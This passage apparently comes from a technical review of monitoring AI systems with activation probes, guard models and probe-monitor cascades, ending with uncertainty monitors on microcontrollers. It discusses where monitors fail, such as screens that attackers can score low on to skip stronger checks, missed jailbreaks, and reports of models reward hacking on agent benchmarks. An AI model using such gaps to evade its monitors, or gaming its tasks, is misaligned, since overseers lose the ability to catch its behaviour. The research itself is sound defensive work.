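These probes added 12% to 52% to the time per prompt, far more than the 1% or so that SingProbe added before the first token. They read every layer instead of three, and the main model was small and the prompts short, so any fixed overhead was a larger share of the total. The test also stopped after one generated token. The attention probe runs only once, so its 14 milliseconds would be 0.7% of a two-second reply. The test ran one request at a time, so it doesn't show how the probes would perform on a busy server.

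The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks each token while the main model produces the next, so the user waits only if the guard is the slower of the two. On an otherwise idle H100, each guard step took 22.2 milliseconds for one reply and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 replies at once, or 0.37 milliseconds per token in the larger batch. The guard ran without CUDA graphs, which would probably have shortened the step for a single reply. The operator still has to pay for the guard's GPU time on every token, unless a probe that needs little compute decides when to call the guard.

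### Which choices make overhead grow

Spanioli and David ran the most informative load test, because they served several kinds of probe in the same software and varied how much of the model each one read. They ran 1,000 probes alongside Gemma-2-9B on a single A100 GPU, using vLLM with CUDA graphs. The last two columns show the share of key-value cache and throughput that remained, compared with the same server without probes.

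| What the probes read | Probe | Weights | State per request | Cache kept | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token | Linear | 6.8 MiB | – | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| | Small network | 110 MiB | – | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| | Full SAE | 115 MiB | – | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| | GateWatch | 26 MiB | – | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| All layers, last token | Linear | 287 MiB | – | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| | Small network | 4,594 MiB | – | 86.8% | 84.9% |
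| | Full SAE | 4,709 MiB | – | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| | GateWatch | 30 MiB | – | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| All layers, all tokens | Linear | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| | Small network | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% |
| | SAE, needed features only | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% |
| | GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% |

Most of these probes were stand-ins. Only 48 of the GateWatch circuits were real, and the rest were copies with different features. The non-GateWatch probes had random weights at every layer except layer 20. Stand-ins are acceptable for measuring speed and memory, which don't depend on the weights' values, but the test gives no evidence that 1,000 such probes would be accurate.

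When reading a single layer, every design kept at least 95% of the model's throughput. Reading all 42 layers lowered throughput by a further 3 percentage points for the linear probes, 12 for the small networks and 15 or 16 for the full SAEs. With all 42 layers read, the small networks' weights took up 4.5 GiB, about a quarter of the language model's size, and the GPU had to read them as well as the model's own weights.

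A full SAE computes 16,384 features at each layer even if the probe uses only a few of them. At layer 20, the encoder takes up nearly all of the 115 MiB, and the 1,000 classifiers that use its output add very little. GateWatch keeps only the encoder rows it uses, so its weights took up about the same space whether it read one layer or 42. But for a single layer, ordinary linear probes were smaller and more accurate than GateWatch.

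**State per request.** The small networks pool the hidden states before they classify them, so the server has to keep a running sum of 3,584 numbers for each of the 42 layers. At 4 bytes per number, this comes to 588 KiB for every request, and the cache shrank to 68.5% of its normal capacity. A linear probe can avoid this, because averaging the hidden states and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores:

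w · ((h_1 + … + h_T) / T) = (w·h_1 + … + w·h_T) / T

The server therefore needs only one running score per probe, or 3.9 KiB for 1,000 probes. Spanioli and David also ran the same linear probes by storing the hidden states of all layers and scoring them at the end. The probes computed the same results, but throughput fell from 95.8% to 85.1% and cache capacity from 99.3% to 76.5%. A small network can't use the running-score shortcut because its hidden units apply a non-linear function, so the order of averaging and scoring changes the result.

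The memory needed for linear probes and small networks grows in proportion to the number of probes. Ten small networks reading all layers would take about 46 MiB, compared with 4,594 MiB for 1,000. Ten full SAE probes would need almost as much memory as 1,000, because they would still need the encoders. GateWatch's overhead depends on the number of different features its probes use, so probes on related topics could reduce it by sharing some features. The copied circuits in the test shared very few, so the GateWatch figures are somewhat pessimistic.

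Under live traffic, a moderate loss of throughput can cause a much larger delay for some users. Spanioli and David tested a server that could handle 11.2 requests per second without probes. At 8 requests per second, they measured the 99th percentile of the time per token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. When probes read all layers and tokens, this time rose by 5.5% with GateWatch, 8.4% with linear probes, 23.7% with small networks and 95.5% with SAE probes.

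Khatri's formula for inline probes would miss part of this overhead because it leaves out the memory that probes take from the cache. An operator choosing a design for a busy server therefore has to measure cache capacity and the latency of the slowest requests as well as the average time per token.

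## Pairing cheap probes with costlier checks

A probe adds far less compute to each request than a separate guard model does. An operator who wants a large monitor's accuracy without running it on every request can combine the two in a cascade, where a probe screens all the traffic and the larger monitor examines only what the probe forwards to it.

### What a cascade costs and what it catches

The expected cost per request is

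cost = c_probe + f · C

where c_probe is the cost of running the probe, f is the share of requests it flags, and C is the cost of running the monitor once.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged fraction f is therefore about 5.1%, and only 1.9% of the flagged requests are harmful. Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one.

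The same probe works well as a screen. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the monitor uses 25%, running the monitor only on the 5.1% of requests that the probe flags brings the total to 0.1% + 5.1% · 25%, or about 1.4%, compared with 25% for running the monitor on every request. The monitor also clears most of the false alarms. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 correct flags and 50 false ones remain. These figures are probably optimistic, because harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average for the monitor too.

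The cascade now catches 86% of harmful requests, fewer than either the probe or the monitor would catch alone, because both have to flag a request. Lowering the probe's threshold recovers some of the loss. In this example, sending another 1% of traffic to the monitor adds compute equal to only 0.25% of the main model's.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a break-even rule for systems that try a cheap language model before an expensive one, and the rule also applies to a probe followed by a costlier monitor. The first stage saves money only if the share of requests it settles alone is larger than its cost divided by the second stage's cost. For the probe above, that ratio is 0.4%, and the probe settles about 95% of requests. A small language model costing 2% as much as the main model would have to settle at least 8% to break even. The share settled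 by the first stage can fall as traffic changes, so the operator has to keep measuring it. Requests sent to the monitor also take longer, because the two checks run one after the other.

The more compute-intensive check can itself be a probe. *D²-Monitor* (2026) screens diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. A linear probe reads every sample, and a larger probe reads only those that show signs of hesitation. On average, this took less computation than running a small network on the last step of every sample and performed almost as well as probes that read all the steps.

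A cascade saves much less when the behavior it targets is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of runs on three agent benchmarks. Even at 50%, a probe that caught 95% of the cheating would send almost half of all runs to the monitor.

### Which cheap screen works best

Anthropic already used separately trained classifiers to block dangerous requests, but using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper method. They trained several classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. All the classifiers read only the prompt.

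Their linear probes differed in how they combined tokens. One used the mean hidden state. Another read the last token of an added question asking whether the prompt was harmful. A third kept an exponential moving average of the token scores s_t and took its highest value:

e_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · e_(t−1)

If three consecutive tokens score 1 and all others score 0, this average reaches 0.875. The ordinary mean over a 1,000-token prompt would be 0.003.

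The researchers also retrained the main model's final layer as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the layers below it. They compared these methods with separate classifiers that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's computation.

| Method | Assumed cost, as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
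| Linear probe, added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% classifier |

The performance measure covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives low rates more weight than an ordinary AUROC does, which suits a rare target. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the compute estimates for the moving-average probe, the mean probe and the retrained layer are illustrative. The 0.1% estimate is generous for a linear probe. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

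Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade that treated every prompt below the screen's threshold as harmless and sent the rest to a classifier based on the largest model. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the screen cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. For budgets below 5% of the largest model's compute, the moving-average probe was the better screen, since the retrained layer alone would use up most of that budget.

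Some cascades slightly outperformed the largest classifier on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so that the screen removes more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. The advantage may not hold against attackers, because the test prompts were not designed to fool these probes, and anyone who can reliably get a low score from the screen avoids the stronger check.

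### Passing on only the uncertain cases

Cunningham and colleagues sent every high-scoring prompt to the more compute-intensive classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues instead forwarded the cases where the probe's prediction was least certain. Their probes use activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a wrong output could cause real harm.

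They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, after removing those that a simple word-based classifier could confidently label. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and examples of tool use. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which matched human judgement 86.7% of the time.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They needed about a millionth of the computation, not counting what Llama had already used to produce the hidden states. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, they caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama caught about 55%. This gap is a good reason to put a stronger check behind the probe when false alarms have to be rare.

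Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset also raised the AUROC to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama model's. An operator who can label a few hundred real conversations may gain more from doing so than from using a larger monitor.

In the cascade, the researchers ranked the cases by probe score, ran a language model on those closest to the median, and averaged its prediction with the probe's. The combination beat both the probe and the language model alone at a range of budgets. It helped even when the language model, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, was less accurate than the probe, so the two must have made different mistakes.

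Choosing cases near the median makes sense when high-stakes and ordinary cases are about equally common. If only 1 case in 1,000 were positive, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would be used to check those. An operator should then centre the uncertain range on the probe's decision threshold instead.

Some of the probe's mistakes look easy for a text monitor to correct. For example, the probe gave a high-stakes score to a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit, and jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores.

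### Google's Gemini probes and the problem of long prompts

Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash have to distinguish them from legitimate security work, which uses much of the same language. They also have to handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request might come before, after or between long stretches of ordinary code.

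Averaging over so many tokens leaves the request with little influence on the result. If 100 of 900,000 tokens belong to it, they have 0.01% of the weight in a mean. Attention pooling has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose q·h is 5 at the harmful tokens and 0 everywhere else, as in the earlier toy example. The 100 harmful tokens then get 94% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

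The MultiMax probe avoids this by using maximums. A small network first turns each token's hidden state into a shorter vector y_t. The probe then has several lists of weights, v_1 to v_H, finds the highest-scoring token for each list, and adds up those scores:

S = Σ_k max_t (v_k · y_t)

Because this score is a maximum, adding harmless text cannot lower it but can cause false alarms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests therefore takes an attention-weighted average over each rolling window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score.

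The table gives error rates in percent. All four probes were trained without long prompts. "Similar but harmless" means legitimate security questions, and jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test data | Linear, mean | Attention | MultiMax | Windowed attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
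| Similar but harmless, short | 11.41 | 10.07 | 4.70 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Similar but harmless, several turns | 8.20 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69 | 9.98 | 15.31 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Several turns | 63.32 | 35.91 | 30.50 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Long prompts | 99.13 | 87.88 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
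| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 5.17 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| New jailbreaks | 47.56 | 43.39 | 44.78 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 3.53 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. This weighting gives MultiMax a higher error than the attention probe, even though MultiMax finds nearly all the long attacks. In these results the attention probe raised almost no false alarms and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

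Better pooling solved only the problem of input length. In conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, the windowed probe still missed a quarter of attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless security conversations. Every classifier in the table missed at least a fifth of the new jailbreaks.

Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%. But the hidden states of long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe performed nearly as well without that expense.

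The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search for new designs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at its own variants of MultiMax. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, indistinguishable from the windowed probe's result given the noise. Design mattered more than luck in training. Choosing the best of 100 randomly initialised copies of a probe typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best and worst designs in that comparison differed by several points.

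Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score, t_0 and t_1. It treats a request as harmless if the score is below t_0 and as an attack if the score is above t_1, and it sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone can therefore classify a request as an attack. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, that is sensible only if nearly all harmless requests score below t_1.

Passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. If every request cost the same, passing on 8% would cost about one twelfth as much, so the requests that reached Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may refer to different thresholds. Sending more requests to Flash than the best setting did made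 the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second stage at every cost, even when its reasoning tokens were counted as free.

These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a very similar combination of probe and classifier, called Constitutional Classifiers++, in the same month. Google tested the probes only on prompts, so the results are not evidence that they could stop a harmful reply partway through.

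### Translating hidden states into text

A text monitor is a poor second check on something the model never wrote down. Goodfire found that its probes caught cases of cheating that chain-of-thought monitors missed. A system that acted only on probe warnings confirmed by such a monitor could discard correct ones.

This problem may be growing. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

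One alternative is a decoder that reads a hidden state and describes it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such decoders from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study:

1. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of a token and writes a short description of it.
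2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original state.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance |h − ĥ|².

The verbaliser does well only if its descriptions carry information about h. The formula doesn't require them to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. After training, the decoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

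Unlike a probe, which reports one property chosen in advance, a decoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the decoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts such descriptions with the output of sparse autoencoders, which still needs interpreting.

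The descriptions can also be wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a decoder may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are false. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. To test whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description from a rhyming task, along with related words. They then turned both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's own state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

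Decoders take far too much computation to run on every token. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, so writing a 120-token description takes about as much computation as generating 120 tokens of the reply. Describing five tokens would take about as much as generating a 600-token reply. If the decoder ran only on the 5.1% of requests that the probe flagged in the earlier example, it would add about 5% to the computation used for generation, on average. The probe's token scores could also help choose which five tokens to describe. A person or another language model would then have to read the descriptions, which would take more time or computation.

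Other researchers have trained "activation oracles", language models that answer specific questions about a hidden state. An oracle's answer would be easier to use in an automatic check than a free-form description, but training an oracle requires examples with known answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their decoders mainly to audit models before release. Lindsey describes a growing need to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and deployment. He writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly is more urgent because models' reasoning is becoming less readable.

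## Probes on microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip with its own processor and memory that runs devices such as sensors, wearables and simple cameras. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested monitoring methods on two microcontrollers. The larger has 2 MB of flash, which permanently stores the program and the network's weights, and 512 KB of working memory. It runs at 216 MHz and typically draws 285 milliwatts. The smaller has 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of working memory, runs at 80 MHz and draws 25 milliwatts. One 8 KB hidden state from an 8-billion-parameter language model would fill an eighth of the smaller chip's working memory.

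Language models that write out their reasoning don't fit on microcontrollers. The networks that do fit classify short sounds or small images. A probe can detect whether such a network is processing an input the way it processed its training data. A difference suggests that the input is unusual and the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't reveal any steps of reasoning.

The reading is useful because nobody labels the inputs in the field, so the device can't measure its own loss of accuracy if a lens fogs up or a microphone degrades. The network's confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement. Ghanathe and Wilton trained an image network at four depths. The deepest was right on 89% of clean images and the shallowest on 72%. On corrupted images, the deepest was right on only 25%, and its calibration error was the highest of the four, at 0.43 compared with 0.28 for the shallowest.

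### Measuring surprise between layers

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, check how well one layer's output can be predicted from the layer before it. Corruption can disturb this relationship even when the network's final confidence stays high. The method works as follows:

1. It taps two or three layers, normally one in the middle of the network and one just before the output.
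2. At each tap, a small matrix compresses the previous layer's output into a vector of 32 to 128 numbers. In image networks, this step also averages over all positions in the image.
3. From this vector, two linear layers predict a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the tapped layer's d values.
4. The probe compares the predictions with the values a that the network actually computes, and measures each gap in units of the predicted spread.
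5. It averages the squared gaps at each tap, then takes a weighted average over the taps.
6. A sigmoid turns the result into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.

In symbols:

e = (1/d) Σ ((a_i − μ_i) / σ_i)²

S = Σ w_k e_k, where the weights w_k of the taps add up to 1

U = sigmoid(β_0 + β_1 S + β_2 m)

The optional term m is high when the network's top class has a low probability or a small lead over the second. If the predicted means and spreads are accurate, e averages about 1 on normal inputs.

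Suppose a tapped layer has four values, and the probe predicts means of (0.8, 0.0, 0.5, 1.6) and spreads of (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4). For a clear image, the network computes (1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 2.0). The gaps are 1, 1, 0 and 1 spreads, so the mean squared gap is e = 3/4 = 0.75. For a foggy image with the same predictions, the network computes (1.4, 0.2, 1.5, 0.8). The gaps are 3, 1, 2 and −2 spreads, so e = 18/4 = 4.5. If the second tap gives values of e of 1.05 and 2.5, and both taps count equally, S is 0.9 for the clear image and 3.5 for the foggy one. With β_0 = −4, β_1 = 1.5 and β_2 = 0, the uncertainty scores are 0.07 and 0.78.

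The prediction layers train on unlabelled data by minimising this penalty for each value:

loss = ½ ((a − μ) / σ)² + log σ

The first term alone would favour a very large predicted spread, which makes every gap look small, so the second term penalises large spreads. Setting the β values and the alarm threshold still requires a small labelled set, preferably one that includes corrupted examples.

By default, Lamaakal and colleagues train the added prediction layers together with the network, which changes the network's weights, so the layers aren't strictly probes. When they froze the network first and trained only the added layers, they kept at least 95% of the improvement in monitoring.

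### Eight-bit weights and lookup tables

Microcontroller software usually works with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers. Each weight becomes one of 256 integers, and multiplying that integer by a shared scale gives approximately the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.537 becomes 54, which stands for 0.54. The product of two such integers can be as large as 16,384, so the chip adds up the products in 32 bits.

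The surprise formula also uses 1/σ. The prediction layers output log σ², so the chip would have to compute exp(−½ log σ²), and exponentials are slow on such hardware. SNAP-UQ instead stores 256 precomputed values of 1/σ and looks up the nearest. If log σ² is −1.39, σ is 0.5 and the table returns about 2. The method limits σ² to between 0.0001 and 100. If the entries are evenly spaced in log σ² over that range, rounding to the nearest one changes a squared gap by less than 3%.

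Storing the added layers in 8 bits instead of 32 cut the total flash memory for one image network from 324 to 292 KB. The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting drops in accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.70.

### What SNAP-UQ adds

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), spoken commands (SpeechCommands) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet). They measured its resource use on a larger and a smaller microcontroller, using the speech and CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison included two kinds of ensemble, which average several predictions. A deep ensemble runs separately trained copies of the network, and an early-exit ensemble combines the outputs of heads at several depths. Each cell below gives flash, then time and energy per input.

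| Chip and task | Plain network | Early-exit ensemble | Deep ensemble | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, speech | 220 KB, 60 ms, 2.1 mJ | 360 KB, 85 ms, 3.0 mJ | 290 KB, 70 ms, 2.5 mJ | 182 KB, 52 ms, 1.7 mJ |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 280 KB, 95 ms, 3.7 mJ | 540 KB, 110 ms, 4.1 mJ | 680 KB, 125 ms, 4.6 mJ | 292 KB, 83 ms, 3.3 mJ |
| Smaller, speech | 140 KB, 170 ms, 6.0 mJ | 320 KB, 240 ms, 8.6 mJ | 210 KB, 200 ms, 7.3 mJ | 118 KB, 113 ms, 4.7 mJ |
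| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 180 KB, 260 ms, 9.5 mJ | Did not fit | Did not fit | 158 KB, 178 ms, 6.4 mJ |

The taps add computation, so they can't be the reason SNAP-UQ appears faster than the plain network in every row. The plain version also ran its own uncertainty calculation, and the SNAP-UQ version had extra software optimisation. The breakdown of running time is a better guide to the taps' overhead. They took 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6% on speech, although they add less than about 2% to the arithmetic. Their weights take about 28 KB.

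The absolute figures are doubtful. Lamaakal and colleagues cite the datasheets of the same two chips that Ghanathe and Wilton used. The smaller chip has 64 KB of working memory, but they report that SNAP-UQ needs 85 KB on it for CIFAR-10. The 320 KB they report for the early-exit ensemble on speech also exceeds that chip's 256 KB of flash. On the larger chip, 3.3 millijoules in 83 milliseconds is an average of 40 milliwatts, a seventh of the chip's typical power. Lamaakal and colleagues either tested on different hardware or counted memory and energy in an unusual way.

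More taps helped only slightly. Two taps scored 0.70 at detecting accuracy drops on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and four scored 0.72 but needed 26 KB more flash and 6 ms more per image. A fifth tap brought no further improvement. Results for a single tap just before the output are inconsistent. The same design scored 0.62 and took 88 ms in one test, but scored 0.68 and took 79 ms in another.

### QUTE: early exits used only in training

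QUTE, the earlier method, builds on the finding that shallower networks are less overconfident on corrupted inputs. An early exit behaves like a shallower network, so averaging several exits gives a better estimate of uncertainty. But exits on early layers need extra layers of their own to be accurate, which added 397,000 parameters to the CIFAR-10 network.

In QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton instead attach several small output blocks to the end of the network and pair each with an early exit. Before each training batch, they copy the weights of one small layer from each exit into its paired block. After training, they delete the exits and the original output, and the device averages the predictions of the remaining blocks. This adds 8,200 parameters. The device tracks its average confidence over the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when that average falls below a threshold. QUTE therefore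 reads no intermediate layer during operation. Without the copying step, the same architecture was 15% worse on average at detecting drops in accuracy.

The table shows the time per input in milliseconds.

| Method | Larger chip, speech | Larger chip, CIFAR-10 | Smaller chip, speech | Smaller chip, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 22.7 | 58.0 | 160.7 | 291.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 45.4 | 116.2 | 321.2 | Did not fit |
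| Early-exit ensemble | 51.7 | 65.4 | 376.3 | Did not fit |
| QUTE | 24.1 | 59.6 | 173.1 | 298.1 |

Ghanathe and Wilton report that QUTE is 31% faster than the early-exit ensemble, which is the average of two results on the larger chip, 53% for speech and 9% for CIFAR-10. On the smaller chip, the early-exit ensemble for CIFAR-10 exceeded the available memory by 270 KB and the deep ensemble exceeded it by 1.9 KB. A slightly smaller deep ensemble might have fitted, though it would have taken about twice as long as the plain network.

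In these four tests, QUTE added 2% to 8% to the plain network's running time, and 8 to 14 KB to its flash use on the smaller chip. SNAP-UQ's taps take a similar share of the time and probably more flash, so any advantage of SNAP-UQ has to come from better detection. Nobody has timed the two methods side by side, and the times in the two papers aren't comparable, because the plain speech network on the larger chip took 23 ms in one and 60 ms in the other.

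### How well these monitors detect failures

The table gives AUROCs for two tasks: telling wrong answers from right ones on a mix of clean and corrupted inputs, and telling unfamiliar kinds of input from correctly classified inputs.

| Task | Plain network | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble | QUTE | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, digits | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
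| Wrong answers, speech | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Wrong answers, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, digits | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, speech | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

SNAP-UQ leads QUTE by 0.01 to 0.03 in every row, but the methods do not seem to have all faced the same test, which weakens the comparison. Lamaakal and colleagues compare SNAP-UQ with seven other methods, and all 42 scores for those methods match, to two decimals, the ones Ghanathe and Wilton had published. Lamaakal and colleagues seem to have reused those scores, although the two studies used different speech categories and different ways of corrupting the sound.

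Another test covered monitoring over time. Each test stream began with 2,000 clean inputs, followed by five stretches of increasingly severe corruption with short bursts of unfamiliar inputs in between. On speech, SNAP-UQ raised the alarm a median of 41 inputs after accuracy had dropped, compared with 55 for the early-exit ensemble and 67 for the plain network.

False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the inputs that fall within an accuracy drop, SNAP-UQ wrongly flagged 4.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.9% for the plain network's output. At a rate of 4.2%, a camera that took one picture a second would raise about 3,600 false alarms a day, so a device should wait for a run of high scores before it reacts.

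Measuring surprise between layers works better for some failures than others. A simpler score measures the distance between a layer's values and each class's average. At the same taps, it was worse than SNAP-UQ at detecting accuracy drops on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.64 against 0.70), but slightly better at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar (0.95 against 0.94).

### When an intermediate head saves energy

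SNAP-UQ always runs the whole network, so its taps only add to the energy per input. A head can save energy if the network stops once that head gives a confident answer. Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI*, measured this on GAP9, a low-power chip with 1.6 MB of on-chip working memory and an accelerator for 8-bit arithmetic. They added three early exits to MobileNetV2, an image network, and trained it to recognise 100 kinds of object. The network stops at the first exit where the top class's probability exceeds a threshold.

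| Stopping rule | Million MACs | Time | Energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at exit 1 | 35.9 | 22.2 ms | 0.9 mJ | 34.6% |
| Always at exit 2 | 94.4 | 26.8 ms | 1.2 mJ | 54.8% |
| Always at exit 3 | 175.0 | 37.5 ms | 1.6 mJ | 77.8% |
| Always at the end | 313.0 | 49.3 ms | 2.1 mJ | 80.3% |
| Confidence of 0.7 | 185 (average) | 35.0 ms | 1.6 mJ | 79.5% |
| Confidence of 0.9 | – | 38.6 ms | 1.7 mJ | 80.7% |

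At a threshold of 0.7, the network did 41% less arithmetic but used only 24% less energy, because the early layers use more energy per operation. Stopping at exit 1 takes 11% of the full network's arithmetic but 43% of its energy. The chip completes about 4 MACs per clock cycle up to that exit, compared with 17 over the whole network, probably because it spends much of the early phase moving data.

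The simpler design of stopping the network at exit 3 for every image uses the same 1.6 millijoules as the adaptive rule but is 1.7 percentage points less accurate.

Whether exits pay off depends on how many inputs stop early. Let e be the energy of the plain network, δ the energy the extra heads add, e_1 the energy of an input that stops at the first exit, and p the share of inputs that do so. With one early exit, the average energy is

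p · e_1 + (1 − p)(e + δ)

Early exits reduce average energy use only if p, the fraction of inputs that stop early, is greater than δ / (e + δ − e_1). Here e is the energy per inference without exits, e_1 is the energy used by an input that stops early, and δ is the energy used by the added heads. The three heads need 1.9% more arithmetic, or roughly 0.04 millijoules. With e = 2.1 and e_1 = 0.9 millijoules, about 3% of inputs have to stop early for the network to break even. If the only exit were at the third position, where e_1 is 1.6 millijoules, about 7% would have to stop early.

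If no input stops early, every input uses e + δ of energy. *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (Jahanbazi, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the worst case, with an input that runs to the end using between e and e + δ. This bound matters because the paper's device, a person detector, has no battery and runs on solar energy stored in a capacitor. If the capacitor runs out partway through an input, the energy already used is wasted.

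The detector built by Jahanbazi and colleagues has two exits. It accepts the first exit's answer if the score is clearly high or clearly low. Otherwise it measures the stored energy again and continues to the second exit if there is enough to finish. If there isn't, it returns the first exit's uncertain answer. The first exit is right 73% of the time and the second 83%, compared with 84% for an ordinary network with a single output. They report 29.6% lower energy consumption than an earlier energy-aware design with one exit, but they also improved the supporting circuits, so the exits may not account for the whole saving.

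An early-exit ensemble gets no such saving because it runs every head on every input. In Ghanathe and Wilton's speech test on the larger chip, this more than doubled the running time.

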